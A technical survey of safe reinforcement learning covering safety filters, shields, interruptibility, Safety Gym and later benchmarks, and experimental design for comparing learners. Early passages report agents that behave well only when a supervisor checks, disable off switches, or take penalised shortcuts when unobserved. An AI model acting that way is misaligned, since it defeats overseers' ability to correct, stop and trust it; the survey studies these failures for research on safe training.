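| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves | Cheats | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest reward, so they account for every effect of the supervisor. Here they found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it retreats to the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see them cheating and realize that the reward needs fixing.

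The researchers also reran simplified versions of the off-switch and whisky tasks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky, so no learner got both right. A designer could get both right with Q-learning by recording the executed action when the agent should ignore the change and the proposed action when it should allow for it.

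Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO, TD3 or SAC, but their analysis suggests how to classify them. PPO, like A2C, learns state values from what happens while the overrides are in force. In the worked example it would value the next state at 6, so it should adapt. Whether TD3 and SAC adapt depends on the implementation. If the software stores executed actions and computes targets from the policy's own next action, they should ignore overrides, as Safe-Sarsa does. If it first passes that next action through the safety layer, they should adapt.

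Exploration is a further problem for the off-policy argument. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, but a shield blocks a forbidden action every time. Langlois and Everitt point out that random exploratory moves do not guarantee enough tries when something else can change the agent's action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends safe interruptibility to several agents, also requires conditions on exploration for Q-learning. If a shield always blocked the action worth 10 in the worked example, Q-learning would never correct its estimate of that action, as with the masked values described earlier.

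Function approximation also weakens the argument, because both convergence proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, each update also shifts the estimates for other states. Overrides change which states the agent visits, so they can change its estimates for other states even when the target formula doesn't depend on the overrides. Rainbow's result shows that a network can still behave as predicted in a small grid, but it is weak evidence about larger tasks.

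**Penalties for intervention** make the reward depend on the override again. Suppose the software records proposals and subtracts 4 from the reward whenever the operator steps in. The next state is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 4, and the Q-learning target falls to 3.6. Whether the penalty helps depends on how the agent can avoid it. If the layer corrects only dangerous speeds, the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing safe ones. In the off-switch task, the agent can avoid it by pressing the button, so the penalty would make matters worse.

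Penalties can also fail if the agent can tell when they apply. In another grid task from Leike and colleagues, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if one is. Both A2C and Rainbow took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

A different approach is to reward indifference directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. They measure this neutrality by

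−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the episode has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always prolongs the episode scores 0. In grid tasks, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. This method deals with resistance to shutdown, not with corrections to individual actions.

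### Flying with the filter on and off

If the safety layer is permanent, the learner usually benefits from adapting to its overrides. Oh and colleagues recommend training a policy with the filter and deploying the two together, which is the case their optimality theorem covers. They tested this with SAC on two tasks with five seeds each, but did not test the policies without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that each policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides.

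Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the benefit and the drawback of this adaptation. Their simulated drone got higher returns with the filter on if PPO had trained with the filter. They also tested the same policies with the filter off. The table gives average returns out of 250.

| How PPO trained | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
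| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return under the filter lost about 85 per cent of that return when the filter was off. A correction weight of 10 removed this loss on average, but lowered the return with the filter on by about 3 points. At that weight, the spread in returns was 14 with the filter and 50 without it, so some runs or starting positions probably still depended on the filter.

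Policies trained without the filter did better with it off, partly because the permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight the drone had to fly, so following the path exactly meant breaking the limits. With the filter on, the policy trained without filter or penalty changed its commands more than twice as abruptly as the one trained with a penalty weight of 1, a sign that its commands kept conflicting with the filter. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations with the filter off, but every kind of policy still broke the limits, so a high return does not show that the filter is safe to remove.

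The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with controllers trained in simulation. Each controller flew two laps of a figure of eight in 15 seconds and repeated the test five times. Out of a possible 375, PPO trained without the filter or a penalty scored 263.5, PPO trained with the filter at a weight of 1 scored 316.1, and PPO trained with a simple penalty for violations but no filter scored 311.7. Training with the filter therefore gave a large gain over plain PPO but only a small one over PPO with a penalty. The filter was on in all of these flights, so the hardware tests show the benefit of adapting to the filter but not how much the controllers came to depend on it.

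### Recent studies of reliance

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aimed to train robots that no longer need the filter. Their filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and limits how fast the robot may approach danger. On a navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts, PPO trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. PPO trained with neither the filter nor a safety penalty learned from its own collisions and did better without the filter, succeeding 51.4 per cent of the time.

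Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals raised success without the filter to 92.7 per cent. Most of this came from the penalty, since PPO trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9 per cent. The filter made more difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement: training with both gave 91.7 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which a penalty cannot guarantee. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. These demonstrations show that a policy can work after the filter is removed, but one that fails in 7 per cent of simulated layouts does not have the filter's guarantee.

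An agent can come to depend on the filter because the filter removes the consequences the agent would otherwise learn from. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) also points to the aliasing and missing gradients described earlier, and proposes a gradual transition between the learned policy and a fixed fallback.

An agent that needs fewer interventions as it trains may still depend on the safety layer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows large corrections early in the training of a drifting car and much smaller ones later. This is encouraging, but the agent may still need the corrections that remain. Carr and colleagues' figures on sudden shield removal, given earlier, show how quickly violations can return. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) tries to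 make the policy itself safer by alternating between training steps for performance and steps for safety. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, it notes that an ordinary filter has to stay on at deployment.

Adding a shield after training makes an agent act suboptimally, because it learned without one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by simulating the retraining with a model of both the environment and the shield, which spares the agent many real episodes. The simulation is less reliable when the environment changes in ways the model cannot predict.

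Temporary overrides call for another kind of training. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains PPO to fly uncrewed aircraft while a supervisor takes control at random times and for random periods. The software records whether the previous action was an override. PPO updates from the probabilities of the actions it proposed, which avoids the on-policy mismatch described earlier. This trains the agent to cope with interruptions, whereas a safely interruptible agent would learn as if it would never be interrupted.

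The two studies that compare returns or success rates with the filter on and off both used PPO, although each presents its method as suitable for any reinforcement learning algorithm. TD3 or SAC might depend less on a filter, because the values they learn from executed actions remain correct without it. But they might do worse, because their value estimates for actions the filter always blocked would be untested. Running the same comparison with TD3 and SAC would show which effect is stronger.

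## What Safety Gym and later benchmark suites can show

Researchers comparing learners under the same safety measure need tasks that all the learners can attempt and a count of violations separate from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered both for simulated robots. It is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on software whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021, but newer suites have kept its tasks and much of its scoring method.

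### Robots, hazards and a separate cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe three robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Point moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it drives independently, so even going straight takes coordination. Doggo walks on four legs, with three controls for each leg. A robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of positions. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. Each combination of robot and task has one version without constraints and two with them, which makes 18 constrained tasks.

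After every step, the environment returns a reward for progress and, separately, a *cost*, which is 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps. In the experiments, the limit on average cost was 25 per episode, so a robot could be unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps and still pass.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping the safety cost separate from the reward because a designer who combines them has to guess how to weigh harm against progress. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer cannot check beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. With a separate cost, the designer specifies that level directly, and the training algorithm finds the penalty.

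The suite scores a training run on the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate matters for real robots because it includes accidents during training. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each score by ordinary PPO's score on the same task. For final cost, they count only the excess over the limit. With a limit of 25, if PPO ends with a cost of 125 and another learner with 45, the other learner scores (45 − 25) / (125 − 25) = 0.2. Final costs of 24 and 0 both score 0.

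### A Lagrangian penalty in one update

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty whose weight, λ, changes during training. The learner maximises

return − λ × (cost − limit),

while a second update raises λ whenever the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, whenever the cost is under.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the robot takes a shortcut through a hazard. The shortcut brings 1.0 more reward than the value function predicted, and 1.8 more cost. The learner scores it as 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.1 and makes it slightly more likely. The latest episodes had an average cost of 45 against a limit of 25, so the weight goes up. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is

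λ = 0.5 + 0.01 × (45 − 25) = 0.7.

The same shortcut now scores 1.0 − 0.7 × 1.8 = −0.26, so the learner makes it less likely. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 0.6 and the shortcut becomes a little more attractive again. Because λ changes only in response to costs the robot has already incurred, a Lagrangian method can't prevent violations early in training, and the cost may swing above and below the limit before it settles.

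Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. It extends TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that keeps each new policy within a set distance of the old one. CPO approximates how a policy change would affect reward and cost, then solves for the best change that should keep the cost within the limit.

Ray and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without a Lagrangian penalty, along with CPO. The table shows averages over the 18 constrained tasks, with three seeds each.

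| Learner | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but exceeded the limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in CPO's approximations and note that the result contradicts the original CPO paper, in which CPO did better. They left out a learned predictor of failures that the original experiments used, and they tuned every method by hand, so the result may not show CPO at its best.

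The Lagrangian penalty is the only safety measure in this study paired with two learners. Under it, PPO kept 24 per cent of its return and TRPO about 30 per cent. The similarity is mild evidence that the penalty works with more than one learner, but PPO and TRPO are closely related. On the Doggo tasks, PPO lost its entire return under the penalty and TRPO lost 92 per cent. Their excess cost was only 0.02, but a robot that makes no progress toward its goals probably meets few hazards.

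### What the suite cannot test

Every robot in Safety Gym takes continuous actions, so DQN can't control one unless somebody divides each control into a few settings. With five settings per control, Point and Car have 25 possible actions each, which DQN can handle, but Doggo has 12 controls and would have 5¹², or about 244 million. Coarse settings also change the task, even on Point. If DQN then did worse than SAC under a safety layer, the cause might be the coarse settings rather than the layer or the learning rule.

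Ray and colleagues scaled all of the suite's actions to run from −1 to 1, based partly on hand-tuning, and they caution that layers that project onto the nearest safe action can be sensitive to this choice. Rescaling one control changes the distances between actions, which can change which safe action is nearest.

Robots that meet the same limit on average cost can behave very differently. One might spend exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode. Another might avoid hazards entirely in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard. Both have an average cost of 25. Safety Gym lets users set the limit to zero, and a single violation would then refute a claim of perfect safety. But no number of episodes without a violation can replace the proof behind a shield.

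All five Safety Gym baselines are on-policy. They trained for 10 million steps on the Point and Car tasks and 100 million on the Doggo tasks. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for research on autonomous driving, attributes this heavy data use to on-policy learning. Ray and colleagues also see a safety problem with on-policy learning, because a learner that can't replay old experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, so they can replay old accidents. They also differ most from PPO in how they respond to corrected actions, so the original baselines leave out the comparison that a designer of a general safety layer would most want.

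Adding SAC to the suite doesn't fully solve this. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used a Lagrangian version of SAC that is included in the code released with Safety Gym, but for which Ray and colleagues report no results. They observe that the suite's reward per step is close to zero, which suits TRPO, PPO and similar learners. A poor score for SAC could therefore come from the size of the rewards.

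### The suites that replaced it

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on supported software. It kept Point, Car and Doggo and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". New tasks include moving around a circle without leaving a safe area, and running as fast as possible under a speed limit. Other tasks limit the robot to camera images, involve several agents, or use robotic hands. The team published 16 algorithms with the suite and tested them in 54 environments.

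*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping team at Peking University, presents a library of several dozen algorithms. It fills the off-policy gap in the original baselines. Its benchmark results page, *Off-Policy Algorithms*, covers DDPG, TD3 and SAC, and the library has a Lagrangian version of each. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) builds on Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit and also aims to test many algorithms on one platform.

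Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe are still public and featured on the project page of their maintainers, PKU Alignment, but development has slowed. In June 2026, the newest version in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* was almost three years old. As of 19 June 2026, OmniSafe's code had last changed in March 2025, according to OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code. OmniSafe's installation notes, as Ecosyste.ms stored them in June 2026, list support only for Python 3.8 to 3.10. Stable tasks make it easier to compare results from different years, but new users may have to install old software to run them.

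OmniSafe's results provide a second test of CPO, using a different team's code. On eight navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, CPO's average cost was 40.1, and it exceeded the limit on every task. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty averaged 28.7. The Lagrangian method also had the lower cost in 2019, but here it still exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks. CPO did well under speed limits, with a cost of 14.1 for the ant and 21.9 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Testing only speed limits would therefore make CPO look much better than testing only navigation.

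### One learner's name, three codebases

The OmniSafe team checked its code by comparing its versions of ordinary learners, which have no safety measure, with those in two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable Baselines3. The table shows some of the average rewards.

| Task and learner | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,247 | 5,380 | 3,079 |
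| Hopper, PPO | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,404 | 2,683 | 2,543 |
| Swimmer, PPO | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Swimmer, TD3 | 98 | 94 | 247 |

PPO's reward on the Ant task is 2.4 times as high in OmniSafe as in Stable Baselines3, while its reward on Swimmer is 2.4 times as high in Stable Baselines3.

Some of this difference comes from settings. The Stable Baselines3 runs used different settings for each task, while OmniSafe used one set throughout. Implementations of the same algorithm also differ in their details. For instance, the version of PPO that Ray and colleagues used stops an update early when the policy has changed enough, and omits other safeguards that most versions include. Scores also vary a lot by chance between runs. TD3's score of 3,079 on the Ant task in Stable Baselines3 has a standard deviation of 1,457. The comparison can't separate these causes.

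A team can easily mistake such gaps for differences between learners. In all three libraries, TD3 beats PPO on the Ant task. But a team that took PPO from OmniSafe and TD3 from Stable Baselines3 would find PPO 40 per cent better. On Swimmer, even a team that uses only one library can be misled, because PPO wins in OmniSafe and Stable Baselines3, while TD3 wins by a wide margin in Tianshou.

Suppose a safety layer reduces every learner's reward by 10 per cent. On the Ant task, PPO from OmniSafe would score 3,866 with the layer and TD3 from Stable Baselines3 would score 2,771. A paper that reported only these two scores would seem to show that the layer suits PPO better, although it reduced both learners' rewards by the same proportion. Running each learner without the layer, in the same code, would reveal this.

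### Sauté RL puts the budget in the state

The method that Sootla and colleagues developed never touches the agent's actions. It changes what the agent observes and what it earns. The agent starts each episode with a safety budget, and the fraction that remains, *z*, becomes part of the state. Every cost reduces it:

new *z* = (*z* − cost / budget) / *γ*,

where *γ* is a discount for later costs, which the experiments set to 1. As long as *z* is zero or more, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Once *z* is negative, it receives a fixed penalty instead.

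With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard, *z* starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 with each unsafe step, reaching 0 after 25 and −0.04 after 26. From then on, every step brings a penalty of, say, −5 until the episode ends, even if the robot avoids every hazard. Sauté RL applies the limit to each episode separately. A robot that drove safely in 39 episodes and spent the fortieth in a hazard would meet a Lagrangian method's limit on average cost, but Sauté RL would penalise it for almost all of the fortieth episode.

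The agent has to observe *z* because the same action in the same place can earn a reward early in an episode and a penalty later. A learner generally has to observe a shield's internal state for the same reason.

The argument that any learner can use the method runs as follows.

1. The next value of *z* depends only on the present *z* and the present cost. The environment with *z* added is therefore an ordinary learning problem with no separate constraint.
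2. Under mild conditions, such as bounded rewards, this problem has an optimal policy that needs to know only the state and *z*. Learners such as PPO and SAC already solve problems of this form.
3. As the penalty grows, the best achievable values approach those of a problem with an infinite penalty. A policy with a finite loss in that problem must stay within the budget with probability 1.

The layer's design supports the claim that it connects to any learner. The software wraps the environment and leaves the learning code almost unchanged, and the agent executes the action it proposed, so it is clear which action to record. In the appendix, Sootla and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the layer connects to any learner with a critic, which would exclude REINFORCE.

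The argument describes an optimal policy under an infinite penalty, but a real learner finds an imperfect policy under a finite one, so the argument doesn't establish that any learner will be safe. A robot that has used up its budget can still drive through more hazards. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent violations during training, when the agent is still learning what triggers the penalty.

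The size of the penalty also matters. In a task where the agent balances a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. At 10,000 and 100,000, such episodes became more common again, probably because penalties so much larger than the rewards (at most 1 per step) make the network's training unstable.

### How the learners differed under Sauté RL

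Sootla and colleagues applied the method to PPO, TRPO and SAC on one task, swinging up a pendulum while avoiding a range of angles. They also tried two learners that build a model of the environment, MBPO and PETS. They trained with five seeds and tested most policies on 100 episodes each. With PPO, TRPO and SAC, every test episode stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of these three learners all had episodes that exceeded it. SAC gave the best overall result. MBPO and PETS also became safe but lost some performance.

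This is good evidence that the method can work with quite different learners, at least on an easy task. It is weaker evidence for safety "with probability 1", as the paper puts it, because a policy that breaks the limit in 3 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 episodes without breaking it.

On the harder tasks, Sootla and colleagues used only TRPO. They explain that TRPO lost less performance relative to its Lagrangian version than PPO and SAC did relative to theirs. The choice is understandable for a study of the method's potential, but it means they ran the harder tests only with the learner whose performance the method had reduced least. How SAC would have done on those tasks remains unknown.

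Those TRPO experiments show how much a result can depend on the task. When the researchers hid *z* from the agent on the pendulum swing-up, it still did well, because every episode started in nearly the same position and the budget ran down similarly each time. On the double pendulum, the agent without *z* became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and got far less reward. A team that tested only the swing-up might have concluded that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

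OmniSafe runs PPO and TRPO under Sauté RL in the same code and with the same limit of 25, so their results can be compared. Each cell in the table gives the average reward and then the average cost.

| Task | PPO | PPO with Sauté | TRPO | TRPO with Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 / 958 | 2,979 / 17 | 6,027 / 933 | 2,508 / 8 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 6,240 / 903 | 2,411 / 19 | 6,097 / 914 | 2,549 / 13 |
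| Point, goals | 25.4 / 56 | 2.0 / 8 | 27.2 / 46 | 1.0 / 7 |
| Car, goals | 33.4 / 58 | −0.7 / 23 | 36.6 / 56 | 1.9 / 5 |
| Car, buttons | 17.5 / 374 | −1.7 / 52 | 22.0 / 343 | −2.0 / 6 |
| Car, buttons (harder) | 21.4 / 313 | −1.9 / 47 | 20.5 / 316 | −2.6 / 75 |

Under speed limits, both learners stayed within the cost budget and kept between 39 and 50 per cent of their reward, but on the navigation tasks they kept almost none. The cost budget alone can't explain this loss, because TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned a reward of 27.0 on the Car goal task at a cost of 26.8, only slightly over budget.

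The two learners also differ in safety. On the easier button task, PPO's average cost was twice the limit and TRPO's was a quarter of it. On the harder one, both exceeded the limit, and TRPO's cost was higher. Costs vary so much between runs that the size of these gaps is uncertain (TRPO's average cost of 75 has a standard deviation of 85). Still, the wrapper kept one learner under the limit but not a closely related one in the same code, which doesn't fit the claim that it makes any learner safe.

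Sootla and colleagues got better results from TRPO in Safety Gym itself. In most test episodes, their agent earned as much reward as one trained with a Lagrangian penalty, but in a few it earned much less, and in a few it exceeded the cost limit. However, they had set that limit to the average cost of an ordinary TRPO agent, so their method only had to reduce the cost of the worse episodes. In OmniSafe's easier button task, the method had to cut TRPO's cost to about a fourteenth.

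According to Ji and colleagues, a user can switch an algorithm to Sauté RL in OmniSafe by replacing only the component that passes data between the environment and the learner. Yet the library lists Sauté versions of PPO and TRPO but not SAC, the learner that did best in the original comparison.

### Current practice in ProSh

*ProSh*, a 2025 method whose theory doesn't assume a particular update rule for the learner, also adds a remaining budget to the state. Unlike Sauté RL, it changes the policy's choices before the agent acts. The agent assigns part of the budget to each action it might take, and a learned *backup critic* estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action. If the policy's expected cost would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action. Suppose the budget is 5, the policy's preferred action has an expected cost of 8, and the safest action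 has an expected cost of 2. Ignoring discounts, the shield picks each half the time, since 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

ProSh's form of safety is looser than Sauté RL's. In a small example from the paper, the limit on cost is 0.5, and the best policy meets it by choosing each of two actions half the time. A classic shield would block one of the actions, and Sauté RL would rule out the policy because one of its paths costs more than 0.5. ProSh allows it because only the average has to stay within the limit. In some tasks, ProSh can therefore earn rewards that Sauté RL's stricter rule forbids, and a chart of average reward and average cost wouldn't show why.

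The safety guarantee also depends on the learner more than its general wording suggests. If the backup critic's error is at most Δ and the discount on costs is *γ*, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − *γ*).

With an error of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the formula gives 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, while the limits in the experiments were 10 and 5. The formula holds for every learner, but the size of the error depends on which states the learner visits, as it does with other learned layers.

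The researchers implemented ProSh only with TD3. They tested it on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, and compared it with two Lagrangian versions of TD3, with CPO and the related on-policy method FOCOPS, and with PPO under Sauté RL. ProSh stayed within the safety limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circle tasks. On the running task HalfCheetah, it earned more reward than all three on-policy methods. On Hopper, PPO with Sauté RL was equally safe and earned the most reward. On the two goal tasks, ProSh's average safety cost was much lower than that of most rivals, though on the Car version it exceeded the limit when the spread between runs was included, and it earned less reward there than CPO and FOCOPS. PPO with Sauté RL was the only method that was always safe on the goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward, which agrees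 with OmniSafe's figures.

These results show that ProSh with TD3 is a strong combination on these tasks, but not how much ProSh itself contributes. CPO and PPO under Sauté RL differ from it in both the safety method and the learner. The Lagrangian versions of TD3 are a fairer comparison because the learner is nominally the same. But the researchers took ProSh's TD3 from Stable Baselines3 and the rival methods from OmniSafe, so the code differs too. In OmniSafe's check of ordinary learners, TD3 from Stable Baselines3 scored lower than OmniSafe's on both HalfCheetah (8,631 against 11,246) and Hopper. If the same held here, the choice of code put ProSh at a disadvantage, and its good results on HalfCheetah would be more impressive. The choice of code could also have affected costs, which OmniSafe's check didn't measure.

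Other recent work on these tasks also has theory that covers more than its tests do. Oh and colleagues' 2025 theorem on perfect filters covers any learning algorithm, but they tested the filter with SAC. Running ProSh with PPO, or Oh and colleagues' filter with TD3, would test the general claims more directly than adding more rival methods to the comparisons.

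## How to compare learners: design, random seeds and reporting

Running ProSh with PPO would show how well that pair performs, but not whether ProSh suits PPO as well as it suits TD3, because PPO and TD3 score differently even without a safety layer. To test the claim that a layer works with any learner, an experiment has to measure how much the layer changes each learner's results, and the researchers have to say beforehand which results would count against the claim.

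### A test the claim could fail

The basic design is *crossed*, meaning researchers run every learner with and without the layer on the same tasks. Four learners, two conditions, three tasks and 20 seeds make 4 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 480 training runs. The layer must stay the same throughout, unlike in the MountainCar experiment, where DQN and Sarsa each had their own shield. If the layer is learned, researchers can freeze it before the comparison starts.

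The choice of learners matters more than their number. PPO and TRPO are so alike that agreement between them is weak evidence that the layer works with other learners. Learners that differ in ways known to matter make a better test, such as whether the update needs the probability of the recorded action, or whether the policy follows the slope of a Q-function. For a layer that projects continuous actions, PPO, SAC and TD3 are a reasonable minimum. But PPO and TD3 differ in several respects, so if the layer helps one and harms the other, the cause is unclear. Modifying a learner can help narrow down the cause, as Leike and colleagues did when they gave Rainbow a Sarsa update.

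Some tasks can't test a safety layer because they give it nothing to prevent. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks. On the easiest versions of two of the eight tasks, ordinary PPO finished within the cost limit with no safety measure.

Each run should also get the same number of steps, not episodes. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. With a fixed number of episodes, the first agent gets far more experience and may look like the faster learner. Safety layers make this problem worse because they change how long episodes last. In Carr and colleagues' maze, a randomly moving agent lasted about four times as long with the shield as without it, so it would get about four times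 the experience from the same number of episodes.

Finally, before seeing any results, the researchers decide how large a difference counts as failure. They might decide that the claim fails if the layer lowers any learner's success rate by more than 5 percentage points, or if its effects on two learners differ by more than 10 points. They should base these thresholds on what a user of the layer could tolerate. If they waited until they had the results, they could always choose thresholds that even the worst learner would pass.

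### The effect on each learner

For each learner, the layer's effect is

effect = result with the layer − result without the layer.

The learner-layer interaction is the largest of these effects minus the smallest. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for four learners steering the robot to its dock.

| Learner (invented figures) | Without layer | With layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
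| PPO | 62 | 80 | +18 |
| A2C | 55 | 70 | +15 |
| SAC | 70 | 84 | +14 |
| TD3 | 72 | 61 | −11 |
| Average | 64.75 | 73.75 | +9 |

The layer helps by 9 points on average, but TD3 loses 11 points and goes from best learner to worst. Averaging over learners, as Krasowski and colleagues did in their main comparisons, would hide that loss. The interaction is 18 − (−11) = 29 points, so the claim fails both thresholds above. The "with layer" column is also misleading on its own, because A2C's 70 per cent looks poor beside SAC's 84 even though the layer helped A2C slightly more.

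The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure effects. In the earlier example of a layer that takes 10 per cent off every learner's reward, PPO loses about 430 points and TD3 about 308. The interaction is therefore about 122 points if effects are measured in points, but zero if they are measured as percentages. Success rates also have a ceiling, since a learner that succeeds 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale in advance as well.

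Chance alone makes the layer's measured effect differ between learners. Suppose that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the layer's true effect is the same for all four learners. With five seeds in each cell of the design, the standard error of each effect (its typical error from chance) is 15 × √(2/5), or 9.5 points. The largest and smallest of the four measured effects would then differ by about 20 points on average. With 20 seeds per cell, they would differ by about 10. Chance could therefore explain an interaction of 29 points with five seeds per cell, but is very unlikely to explain it with 20.

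Tomilin and colleagues ran a small crossed comparison of this kind, training PPO and SAC with and without a Lagrangian penalty on four tasks for 500 million steps per run. Without the penalty, SAC exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks, while PPO stayed within it on one, in which a humanoid robot walks under a low ceiling. With the penalty, SAC stayed within the limit on all four, and on the low-ceiling task it also scored 4,988 to PPO's 2,719. PPO scored higher on two other tasks, where SAC's costs settled at 5.4 and 0.4 against a limit of 25, while PPO used most of its allowance. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of learner perform comparably. That is a fair summary of the scores, but on those two tasks the same type of penalty left SAC's costs far lower than PPO's.

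Normalisation, which keeps the values inside a neural network within a steady range, has nothing to do with safety, but it shows more clearly how an add-on's effect can depend on the learner. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times per task and added normalisation to both. PPO's results became more consistent from run to run, while SAC's were mostly no more consistent than before, and sometimes less. Both learners kept their default settings, so a retuned SAC might respond better.

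### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Failing to find a significant difference between learners does not show that they respond alike, though researchers often conclude that it does. In the MountainCar results, the shield's effects on how often DQN and Sarsa reached the goal differed by 27 percentage points, which narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 55 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction and also with a very large one.

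Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) stress in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a non-significant result means only that the evidence was too weak to establish a difference. If non-significance counted as success, a designer could get a safety layer to pass by using very few seeds.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two effects are similar. It starts by assuming that they differ by at least a set margin. To reject that assumption, researchers compute a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the effects and check that all of it lies within the margin. They use 90 per cent rather than 95 because each end of the interval serves as a separate one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

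Suppose the margin is 10 points, results vary between seeds by 15 points as before, and the measured difference between two learners' effects is 3 points. With five seeds per cell, the interval runs from about −20 to 26 and the test fails, but with 100 seeds it runs from about −2 to 8 and the test passes. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case. If the two true effects are identical, the experiment needs about 78 seeds per cell to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Doubling the margin to 20 points cuts that to 20 seeds.

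Many designers need to show only that no learner loses more than the threshold, not that the layer helps every learner equally, so researchers can check just the lower end of each learner's interval. In the invented table, with 20 seeds, the interval for SAC's gain of 14 points has a lower end of about 6, well above a threshold of −5.

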